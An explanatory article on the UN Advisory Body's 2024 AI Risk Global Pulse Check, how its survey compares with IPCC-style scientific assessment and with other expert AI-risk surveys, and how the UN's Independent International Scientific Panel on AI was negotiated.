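# The UN's 2024 expert survey on AI risk and its international scientific panel on AI

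## The UN advisory body on AI and what a scientific assessment is

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 people, to recommend how countries should govern AI together. In May 2024, the Advisory Body surveyed 348 experts about the risks of AI in its AI Risk Global Pulse Check (the Pulse Check). In September 2024, it proposed that the UN create an international scientific panel on AI, citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one precedent. The UN General Assembly established the proposed panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), in August 2025, and the Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026.

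The survey and the Panel both collect expert judgment about AI, but they are different kinds of exercise. The Panel's work is scientific assessment, and the IPCC is the clearest example of what that involves because it has been producing assessments for almost forty years.

### The Advisory Body

According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the members came from 33 countries and from government, business and civil society, and the UN picked them from over 2,000 nominations. The Advisory Body's slides give a lower count of just over 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Members served in a personal capacity, so those employed by a ministry or an AI company did not speak for their employer.

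The terms of reference, annexed to the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gave the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI one year. It was to analyse the options for international governance in broad terms by the end of 2023 and submit a second report by 31 August 2024. The second report could include detailed recommendations for a new international agency for AI. The Advisory Body also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which left little room for intrusive measures.

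The advisory body published its interim report in December 2023, less than two months after its launch. In it, the members set out guiding principles and argued for working out which functions AI governance needs before choosing an existing institution to copy. The final report followed on 19 September 2024, after consultations with more than 2,000 people. The members describe it as "a majority consensus" and add that no member is expected to endorse every point, so any one recommendation may not have had the support of all 39.

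The Advisory Body based much of its argument for a UN role on a count of the countries taking part in seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Seven countries had joined all of the initiatives, and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. It recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building countries' capacity, a global fund for AI, a global framework for AI data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

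None of these would have power over a company or a state. The terms of reference had invited a proposal for an agency, and the members considered one, but they concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to verify and enforce. They added that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They named developments that might change their conclusion, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain.

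### A survey, an assessment and a regulator

A survey of expert opinion records what a particular group of people believe at a particular time. A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research, whose authors state what is known, how firmly, and where experts disagree. A regulator, in the sense that matters here, has legal powers to demand information, inspect, and penalise those who break the rules. (The Advisory Body was none of these. It gave policy advice.)

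Take the statement "AI harms will become substantially more serious within 18 months".

People running a survey can put that sentence to respondents as it stands and have an answer within two weeks. The Pulse Check ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The result is the percentage who agree, perhaps broken down by region or profession. It measures what the respondents expect, so it can be accurate even if the harms stay flat over the next 18 months. It gives little information about their reasons, since one respondent may be thinking of fraud with cloned voices and another of autonomous weapons when they give the same answer. Still, a survey can cover questions on which researchers have published very little, and there are many of those because the technology changes so quickly.

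Scientists assessing the statement would first have to define which harms it covers, how to measure their seriousness, and what baseline to use. They would then review the published research on each kind of harm. They might report strong evidence that one kind is growing, conflicting studies on another, and no basis in the literature for a forecast 18 months ahead. The lack of a basis for a forecast would also be a finding, even if it frustrated a minister who wanted a yes or a no. The scientists would inform governments' choices without recommending a law, an approach usually described as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

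An assessment can summarise the evidence without bringing scientists who disagree closer together. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes synthesising evidence from forming consensus, and argues that AI policy had some synthesis but no established process for forming consensus. (NeurIPS is a leading AI research conference, and the paper predates the UN Panel.) For the 18-month statement, synthesis would mean describing the disagreement, while forming a consensus would mean getting the scientists who disagree to debate it and agree on a wording.

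A regulator could order developers to report incidents, send inspectors, or restrict a product without first settling whether the statement is true. The Advisory Body points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its comprehensive safeguards agreements have 182 signatory states, and the threat of Security Council action backs its inspections. An inspector with the right powers can also demand to see records of harm that a developer keeps private, which assessors have to work without.

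### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC was founded in 1988, and its members are countries. Its main products in each cycle are three reports, which cover the physical science of climate change, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions). A synthesis report follows. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, notes that the IPCC's rulebook requires the reports to be "neutral with respect to policy".

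First, experts meet to draft an outline. The member governments then decide in a plenary session whether to go ahead with the report, and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The outline is only a list of chapter titles with indicative bullet points, but it gives governments an early chance to influence the report. In *Governmental Approval*, a study based partly on observing plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, De Pryck recounts that some governments have opposed even including terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage.

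Governments and accredited observer organisations then nominate experts as authors. The Bureau, a committee that member governments elect, selects from these lists and may add people it knows through their publications. Under its procedures, the IPCC (2013) aims for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and experienced contributors. Each author team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

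The authors assess existing research. They give priority to peer-reviewed work, though the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that they may also use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves. Where scientists disagree and each side has substantial support, the authors must present both positions and the arguments for them.

The first draft goes to outside experts, normally for eight weeks. The authors revise it and send the second draft, with a first draft of the summary for policymakers, to experts and governments at the same time, for at least another eight weeks. Each chapter has review editors to make sure the authors deal with every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies once the report is finished. After the second review, governments comment in writing once more, on the summary alone. For the fifth assessment, which took six years, the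 Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* counts more than 830 lead authors and review editors, about 2,000 expert reviewers and over 140,000 comments.

The authors use calibrated language, meaning words with fixed definitions, to show how sure they are. They base their confidence in a finding on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. Some terms also correspond to numerical ranges, such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Readers can therefore tell well-supported findings from tentative ones and compare them across chapters written by different teams.

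The IPCC is best known for the last step, in which government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and agree each sentence in dialogue with the authors. This usually takes a week. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they withdraw with the authors to a "huddle" at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which may meet for days. When no wording satisfies everyone, the disagreement can go into a footnote or the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence. De Pryck observes that delegates generally cannot alter a statement against the authors' will without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism, though the authors are under strong pressure to compromise.

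Only the summary goes through this process. Governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, without negotiating the text, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. The summary can still affect the chapters, because the rules allow changes to them after acceptance where consistency with the summary requires it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* estimates that a full cycle takes six to seven years. The sixth cycle lasted nearly eight, from October 2015 to July 2023, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. The current one began in July 2023, and its synthesis report is due in 2029. An 18-month forecast would cover only a quarter of a six-year cycle.

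### What government approval buys and what it costs

Governments that have approved every sentence of a summary find it hard to dispute the contents afterwards. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the fourth assessment report's contents. This helps in climate negotiations, where delegates are not supposed to reopen findings that their own governments have approved. De Pryck regards approval as one of the main reasons for the IPCC's standing with policymakers, and adds that most government comments make the summary clearer.

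A government may approve a report's summary and still not fully support the report. In 2018 the United States joined other governments in approving the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but added a note to the minutes that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. At that year's climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

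The bargaining is worst when a finding bears on a live negotiation. During the fifth assessment, governments fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had worked. Both bore on the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained afterwards that the summary for policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. Authors have some leverage too. When delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. But the easiest way to get a sentence approved is often to make it vague, and the resulting finding may be of little use to governments.

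Approval also takes time, and since 2024 governments have been unable to agree when to publish the three main reports of the current cycle. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three by 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to Basu (2026), *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. They argue that a longer schedule protects scientific rigour, eases the burden of review and lets more countries take part. Critics see this as delay, and a climate envoy from a Pacific island state, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), called it a "travesty". But the argument about review has some merit, because the process gives governments such a large role that even those with small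 climate departments have to comment on thousands of pages.

In October 2026, a week of IPCC talks in Addis Ababa ended without agreement on a timetable for its three reports, as had the previous five meetings. Delegates had narrowed the choice to four schedules, listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). The last report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest schedule and in July 2029 under the slowest. Governments have spent nearly three years on the timetable, and the remaining ten-month difference determines whether the stocktake can use the reports.

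The talks resumed online in December and ended early on the 4th with a budget for 2027, but governments put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The IPCC emphasised in its press release that work on every planned report can continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group writing the physical science report, called that account "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

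## The AI Risk Global Pulse Check: who was asked and what they answered

The Advisory Body had about ten months to write its final report, far too little for an IPCC-style review of the literature. To learn how experts saw the risks of AI, it asked the office of the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, which housed its secretariat, to survey them. The office ran the Pulse Check in May 2024. The Advisory Body reported first that 71 per cent of the 348 respondents were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially worse within 18 months.

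### Who took part

The envoy's office drew its invitees from its own contacts and the Advisory Body's, including people who had joined the Advisory Body's "deep dives", expert discussions on subjects such as children, gender, the environment and armed conflict. While the survey was open, the office invited more people through earlier respondents' recommendations and regional networks, to get more answers from parts of the world that discussions of AI often leave out.

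The respondents came from 68 countries. By nationality, 175, or half, belonged to the UN's Western European and Others Group (WEOG), which here includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. Another 67 were from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. Seventy-two respondents were American and 14 were Chinese. Counting people by where they live raises the WEOG share to 57 per cent, because 38 nationals of other regions lived in WEOG countries and only 15 WEOG nationals lived elsewhere.

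The respondents were 191 men, 155 women and two non-binary people. The balance of men and women was almost the same inside and outside WEOG, so it does not explain differences between the regions' answers.

The respondents had a wide range of expertise, and the Pulse Check's results reflect the views of people who study or govern AI more than those of people who build it. Only 127 respondents, a little over a third, reported technical experience of training or developing AI. About three-quarters reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI and other technology, and about half worked in academia. Respondents could choose more than one category.

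### What the UN asked

The main question asked respondents for their "current overall level of concern that harms (existing or new) resulting from AI", as the UN worded it, "will become substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". They answered on a five-point scale:

1. Not concerned
2. Slightly concerned
3. Somewhat concerned
4. Concerned
5. Very concerned

Read literally, the question is about change. A respondent who thought AI was already doing terrible damage, but expected it to stay at its present level, should have chosen 1. It is hard to know how many people read it that way. The scale also has four levels of concern but no option for people who expected harms to decline. The UN did not define the difference between "somewhat concerned" and "concerned".

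Respondents then rated 14 example areas of harm on the same scale. They also said whether their concern had changed over the past three months, and whether they expected AI to develop and spread faster over the next 18 months than over the previous three. Several open questions covered emerging trends and the groups most at risk.

### What they answered

On the main question, 40 per cent of respondents were very concerned, 31 per cent concerned, 18 per cent somewhat concerned, 9 per cent slightly concerned and 2 per cent not concerned. Half had become more concerned over the previous three months, nearly all the rest were as concerned as before, and almost nobody had become less concerned.

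Of the respondents, 74 per cent expected technical change in AI to accelerate, and 89 per cent expected adoption by businesses and governments to accelerate. Those who had built AI were slightly less likely than the others to expect faster technical change (71 against 76 per cent) and more likely to expect faster adoption (94 against 87 per cent).

The table gives the results for the 14 areas. The averages are on the five-point scale.

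| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Very concerned | Average, WEOG | Average, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity (such as disinformation and impersonation) | 78% | 51% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 46% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequalities from unequal control and ownership of AI | 74% | 48% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors (such as crime and terrorism) | 72% | 42% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
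| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% | 38% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Use by states that harms individuals (such as mass surveillance) | 65% | 33% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 37% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Use by companies that harms customers or users | 61% | 29% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields (such as medical misdiagnosis) | 58% | 32% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
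| Environmental harms | 55% | 26% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 54% | 27% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| Harms to labour | 52% | 22% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems (such as loss of human control) | 42% | 16% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems (such as flash crashes) | 38% | 11% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Most respondents were concerned or very concerned about 12 of the 14 areas. The two exceptions were unintended harms from AI systems acting on their own or interacting badly with one another. Of the minority who were very concerned about these harms, one in six named AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, among the trends likely to have the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

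Respondents singled out marginalised communities and the global South as likely to be harmed, along with children, women, young people, creative workers and people whose jobs are easy to automate. The Advisory Body used these answers to support its view that policymakers should start by identifying who is vulnerable, because a list of risks doesn't show who each risk would harm.

### Differences between groups

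African respondents were the most concerned overall, with an average of 4.26, followed by those from Latin America and the Caribbean (4.07), Eastern Europe (4.00), WEOG (3.93) and Asia-Pacific (3.79). The share who were concerned or very concerned was nearly identical in Africa (73 per cent) and WEOG (72 per cent), but 58 per cent of African respondents were very concerned, against 37 per cent in WEOG.

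Regions also ranked the harms differently. WEOG respondents worried most about information integrity, while Africans and Latin Americans worried most about states using AI in armed conflict (averaging 4.45 and 4.43). Latin Americans were much more worried than WEOG respondents about jobs (3.96 against 3.36), though only 30 took part. Respondents from outside WEOG were more concerned about 12 of the 14 areas. One of the widest gaps was over unintended autonomous actions, so loss of control was not an especially Western worry in this sample.

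Women were more concerned than men about all 14 areas. On the main question, the published subgroup averages come to about 4.14 for women and 3.85 for men. The gaps were widest for human rights violations (0.63 points), discrimination (0.60) and environmental harms (0.54), and there was almost no gap for malicious use by non-state actors.

Respondents with technical experience were almost as concerned as those without it, averaging 3.95 on the main question against 4.00. Among men, those who had built AI were slightly more concerned than those who had not (3.89 against 3.82), while among women they were slightly less concerned (4.07 against 4.17). The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that the alarm came from people with no hands-on knowledge.

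Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Even in a random sample, chance alone could produce a gap of about a quarter of a point between two groups of around 170 people. Only three of the 14 gaps between WEOG and the other regions exceed that (inaccurate information, unintended autonomous actions and corporate use), compared with ten of the 14 gaps between women and men.

### What the figures support

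"Concern" combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. One respondent might answer "concerned" because they think a wave of cloned-voice fraud is almost certain but bearable, and another because they think an AI-assisted terrorist attack is improbable but horrifying. The UN did not ask for the probabilities that would distinguish these answers. A government deciding how to spend its money would need to know which kind of risk it faced, since the first calls for better routine policing and the second for precautions against an unlikely disaster.

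The short horizon matters most for interpreting the risks at the bottom of the table. Respondents ranked loss of human control over AI systems low for the 18 months to November 2025, but someone who expects it in the 2030s could consistently have been unconcerned about that period. The 42 per cent figure therefore does not show whether respondents thought it a minor risk in later years.

Those 18 months are now over, but nobody can check whether the answers were right, because the UN did not specify any harm that would have to occur or any quantity that would have to rise.

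The 348 respondents were not a random sample of any defined population, although the UN's description of them as "a strong, balanced global sample" is fair for the mix of regions and sexes. The UN did not publish the number of people it invited, so the response rate is unknown. For a companion survey on the opportunities of AI, run that August, it reported over 1,000 invitations and a little over 120 replies. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its risks, and those who had just spent an afternoon discussing AI and armed conflict with the Advisory Body may have worried more than their colleagues. Both effects would push the figures up, by an unknown amount. The survey found that 71 per cent of these respondents were concerned or very concerned, but the share among AI experts in general may be different.

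The large share of WEOG respondents has little effect on the overall average. If each of the five regions counted equally, however many people answered from it, the average would be (3.93 + 4.26 + 4.07 + 4.00 + 3.79) ÷ 5, or about 4.01, compared with the reported 3.98. Any regional weighting would give an average between 3.79 and 4.26. But equal weighting gives only 13 Eastern Europeans as much influence as 175 WEOG nationals. If one of the 13 had answered "not concerned" instead of "very concerned", that region's average would have fallen by 0.31, about two-thirds of the gap between the most and least concerned regions.

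The Advisory Body argued that the regional and gender differences showed the importance of inclusive representation when countries try to agree on which risks they share, since a narrower group might set an agenda that misses other people's concerns. The overall level of concern does little to support this argument, because it barely changes with the regional mix. The ranking of harms supports it better, since a panel drawn only from WEOG would have put disinformation clearly first, while one drawn from Africa and Latin America would have put military use first. The evidence for including women is stronger still, although the Advisory Body gave region and gender equal emphasis.

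### Surveys that ask for probabilities

The UN has promoted the Pulse Check as the most comprehensive global exercise of its kind. That may well be true of its regional reach, but researchers had already surpassed it in size and method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. About half of them rated their concern about 11 scenarios over the next 30 years. False information came first, as it did in the Pulse Check, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Two quite different groups of experts, considering very different time horizons, ranked the same worry first, which makes it less likely that the Pulse Check's top result was an accident of whom the UN happened to know.

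Grace and colleagues warn that their concern question cannot separate scenarios that respondents found especially disastrous from those they found especially likely, but they also asked for probabilities. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. Those answers are rough guesses, but they are probabilities for a defined kind of outcome, and other people can dispute them.

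The same survey shows how researchers can check for self-selection. The team invited everyone they could contact who had published at six leading AI venues, around 20,000 people, and 15 per cent took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the group behind the survey defends its method, the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability for extinction or a similar disaster was also 5 per cent, so the result did not depend on people with a long-standing interest in the danger. The UN could not have calculated a response rate for its own survey without a fixed list of invitees.

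A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what the Pulse Check set out to do. It surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025, as the Pulse Check's 18-month period was ending. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The researchers defined each level; "catastrophic", for example, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

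The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities (AI systems able to cause mass harm through deception or weapons design, for instance) and 12.8 per cent for false or misleading information. So many experts can find a risk concerning even though its estimated chance of catastrophe is much lower than another's.

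Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most, so concern can be compared directly with estimated severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came near the top on both measures. Overreliance on AI came eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Part of this gap may reflect who answered, since the experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their concerns from the whole list. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat the Pulse Check's table as a ranking of dangers.

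The Delphi study also has weaknesses. It treats a $100 billion loss as equal to a million deaths, which the researchers accept is questionable. They also caution that specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The panel was far less global than the Pulse Check's. Of the experts who gave a region, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe, three people were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa, compared with 67 Africans in the Pulse Check.

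*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, shows how much estimates of AI risk depend on how the event is defined. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median was 0.08 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly. An expert who gave all three answers could have ticked either "very concerned" or "somewhat concerned" on the UN's form without contradiction.

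The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to forecast figures that can later be checked against published data, such as the FBI's annual total of losses from cyber-enabled crime. That total was nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected it to be $25 billion in 2026 with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress.

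## The proposed scientific panel, the IPCC model and the panel created in 2025

The Advisory Body wanted experts around the world to answer a risk survey every year, so that their concerns would help set the agenda for talks between governments. It proposed that an international scientific panel run the survey, and creating this panel was the first of the seven recommendations in its final report. The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 but did not assign it the survey.

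Others had already suggested a body of this kind. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) described a "Commission on Frontier AI" that would build expert consensus much as the IPCC does. That October, *Proposal for an International Panel* (Suleyman, Cuéllar et al., 2023) made a similar suggestion. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who co-wrote the October proposal, also sat on the Advisory Body.

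### The argument for a panel

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did not set out its case as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Governments lack a shared and impartial picture of AI.
2. They need one before they can agree on common policies.
3. A body of experts that synthesises existing research can supply it.
4. The UN is the right host for that body.

The Advisory Body argued that governments lack a shared understanding of AI, that policymakers cannot easily separate hype from reality, and that their confusion gives large AI companies an advantage. It also worried that research would follow financial interests as fundamental work on AI moved into private companies. One example it gave was the term "open-source AI", which companies have an interest in defining loosely, and it wanted the panel to coordinate work on a better definition.

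Few people dispute that governments know too little about AI. Companies hold much of the missing evidence, and a panel that reviews published research would not see it either. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper based on an expert workshop, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) add that competition and legal worries could influence which data companies agree to share. The Advisory Body hoped that the UN could offer a "safe harbour" where researchers from companies and rival countries would exchange ideas, but companies can decline to take part without penalty. Still, a panel could help governments without their own AI experts just by sorting through what is already public.

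The Advisory Body used the example of climate change to argue that shared understanding comes before common policy. It credited the IPCC with making cooperation easier and steering climate negotiations towards concrete decisions. Pouget and colleagues likewise call shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, but add that it does not guarantee cooperation.

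But AI changes too quickly for IPCC-style assessment cycles. Governments that waited for such a report would be agreeing on policies for systems that companies had replaced years earlier. Even a yearly report may be too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why they published an update between editions of the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. The Advisory Body warned that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, their response may come too late.

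Its answer was to have the panel publish more often than the IPCC, with an annual report, quarterly research digests and ad hoc reports on new risks as they emerged. This answers part of the objection but does not show that agreement on the science has to come first, and one of the Advisory Body's own examples suggests it does not. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no counterpart to the IPCC. It gets countries to follow common standards through peer review and damage to the reputation of those that fail. The climate example supports a weaker claim, that a shared account of the evidence makes agreement easier.

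A body that synthesises research can supply an overall picture only if there is enough research to synthesise. Ho and colleagues found relatively little on the risks of advanced AI. By comparison, they point out that 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment. Pouget and colleagues consider AI's effects harder to measure and predict than those of climate change.

Weak evidence also makes a panel more vulnerable to political influence. Ho and colleagues observe that if states nominate the experts, AI lacks a discipline as robust as climate science to protect the findings from political interests. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI but expected governments and the companies whose systems it would assess to put strong pressure on it to understate the risks. They thought the IPCC had given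 way to such pressure and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change.

Ho and colleagues suggest that a new body could start by agreeing on common concepts, as the UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES did, and publish research agendas to attract scientists to neglected questions. The Advisory Body also asked its panel to identify areas that needed more research. A panel can do that even when measurements are immature, although it would often have to admit ignorance in its first reports. The annual survey could have covered some of the gaps.

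The Advisory Body argued that the UN is the right host for the panel because every country belongs to it. A UN panel could draw on scientists whom smaller initiatives leave out, and countries would not each have to pay for the same work. Critics can reply that AI is already assessed elsewhere, including by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and in the International AI Safety Report.

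These efforts are narrower, however. Only a few dozen countries, mostly rich ones, took part in the first International AI Safety Report, which covered the risks of general-purpose AI and left out its benefits. Ireland's representative objected in writing that the interim version was too negative in tone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier, partly to complement the UN Panel, so the two overlap less than they might have.

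Pouget and colleagues accepted that the UN should host a scientific process, but they recommended two separate reports. Governments would help write a broad UN report over several years, as in the IPCC, while independent scientists elsewhere would produce a faster annual report on advanced AI. They warned that a UN process led only by scientists could dilute the content on risk and still lack the political legitimacy that comes from involving governments. This is a serious objection to the Panel, which the Advisory Body proposed and the General Assembly created as a body of independent scientists.

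### Three designs compared

In its report, the Advisory Body named the IPCC, IPBES, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation and the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research as precedents. It wrote that none was perfectly suited to AI and that they "should not be replicated directly". The table compares the IPCC with the proposal and with resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

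| | IPCC | Advisory Body's proposal | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 195 governments; outside experts write the reports | 30–50 experts serving in a personal capacity | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, at most two of the same nationality or affiliation |
| Who appoints | An elected Bureau selects authors, mostly from nominations by governments and observer organisations | Not stated; states nominate some candidates and others nominate themselves, as for the Advisory Body | The General Assembly, from a list that the Secretary-General recommends after an open call |
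| Term | Authors serve for one report | 3–5 years for the panel at first; members could rotate | Three years |
| Outputs | Three main reports and a synthesis per cycle, plus occasional special reports | Annual report, quarterly digests, ad hoc reports and an annual expert risk survey | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs if the Panel finds them necessary |
| Government approval | Line by line for summaries | None | None |
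| Secretariat | Its own, in Geneva, at the World Meteorological Organization | A new UN AI office, with UN agencies | Staff from across the UN system |
| Funding | Voluntary contributions, mainly from governments | No budget given; members serve on a voluntary basis | Existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that donors must make public |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts, adaptation and mitigation | AI capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

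The Panel is much closer to the proposal than to the IPCC. Governments appoint its members, but they do not approve the outline or summary of its report, or comment on the drafts. Like the IPCC's reports, the Panel's report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

The Assembly cut back the proposal, replacing the quarterly digests and ad hoc reports with optional briefs. The Panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research. A new expert survey would fit that task poorly because it would produce new data.

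The military exclusion is a larger loss, because states' use of AI in armed conflict was among the main worries in the Pulse Check. Many AI systems also have both civilian and military uses, and the resolution contains no test for deciding where the Panel's work must stop.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not specify who checks the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or when a member should stand aside. It also invited companies to help fund the Panel, so companies with a stake in the findings may pay for part of the work. The only stated safeguard is publication of their contributions.

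### From the Global Digital Compact to the resolution

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Its section on AI, *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, commits them to creating the Panel and the Global Dialogue, an annual UN meeting on AI governance. Drafts of the Compact had included the idea of a panel since at least August, in line with the Advisory Body's interim report, so the idea was already on governments' agenda before the final report came out.

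The Compact left the details to later negotiations. The President of the General Assembly chose the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the negotiations, and the ambassadors held the first consultation on 17 January 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators* (2025). Their first outline of the Panel, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), included "horizon scanning" and early warnings about fast-moving technologies, but the resolution left out both.

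The hardest question was how much influence governments should have. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. By his account, developing countries wanted a greater role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance. Global North countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke took part on one side, but the successive drafts are consistent with his account.

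In March, the co-facilitators proposed dividing the Panel into two committees. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, describes an Expert Committee of 20 people chosen by the Secretary-General and an Advisory Committee of 40 elected by the General Assembly. The Expert Committee would have controlled the Panel's work, and the Advisory Committee would have contributed to it.

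In May, they replaced this with a single 40-member panel and a new intergovernmental body, the Plenary on AI. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, governments would have met in the Plenary twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. A 20-person committee would have appointed the Panel's members. The Plenary would have elected half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. This draft came closest to the IPCC model, although the Plenary would not have approved reports.

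The co-facilitators dropped the proposed Plenary and appointment committee after less than three weeks. Under their second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, issued on 4 June, the Secretary-General would propose a list of 40 people and the General Assembly would appoint them. Candidates were only "encouraged" to disclose conflicts of interest.

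*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, called this draft a "clear regression" because it gave states more control over appointments and civil society a smaller part in the Global Dialogue. The Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, refused to support the draft for nearly opposite reasons. The bloc wanted governments to have the leading role and developing countries to get more help with their own AI policies and regulation.

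The co-facilitators made several concessions in the third revision of the *Terms of Reference*, on 24 June. Disclosure became compulsory, and no more than two members could share a nationality. The Panel would update the General Assembly up to twice a year instead of once, and hear governments' views. These meetings let governments comment on the Panel's work without controlling its text.

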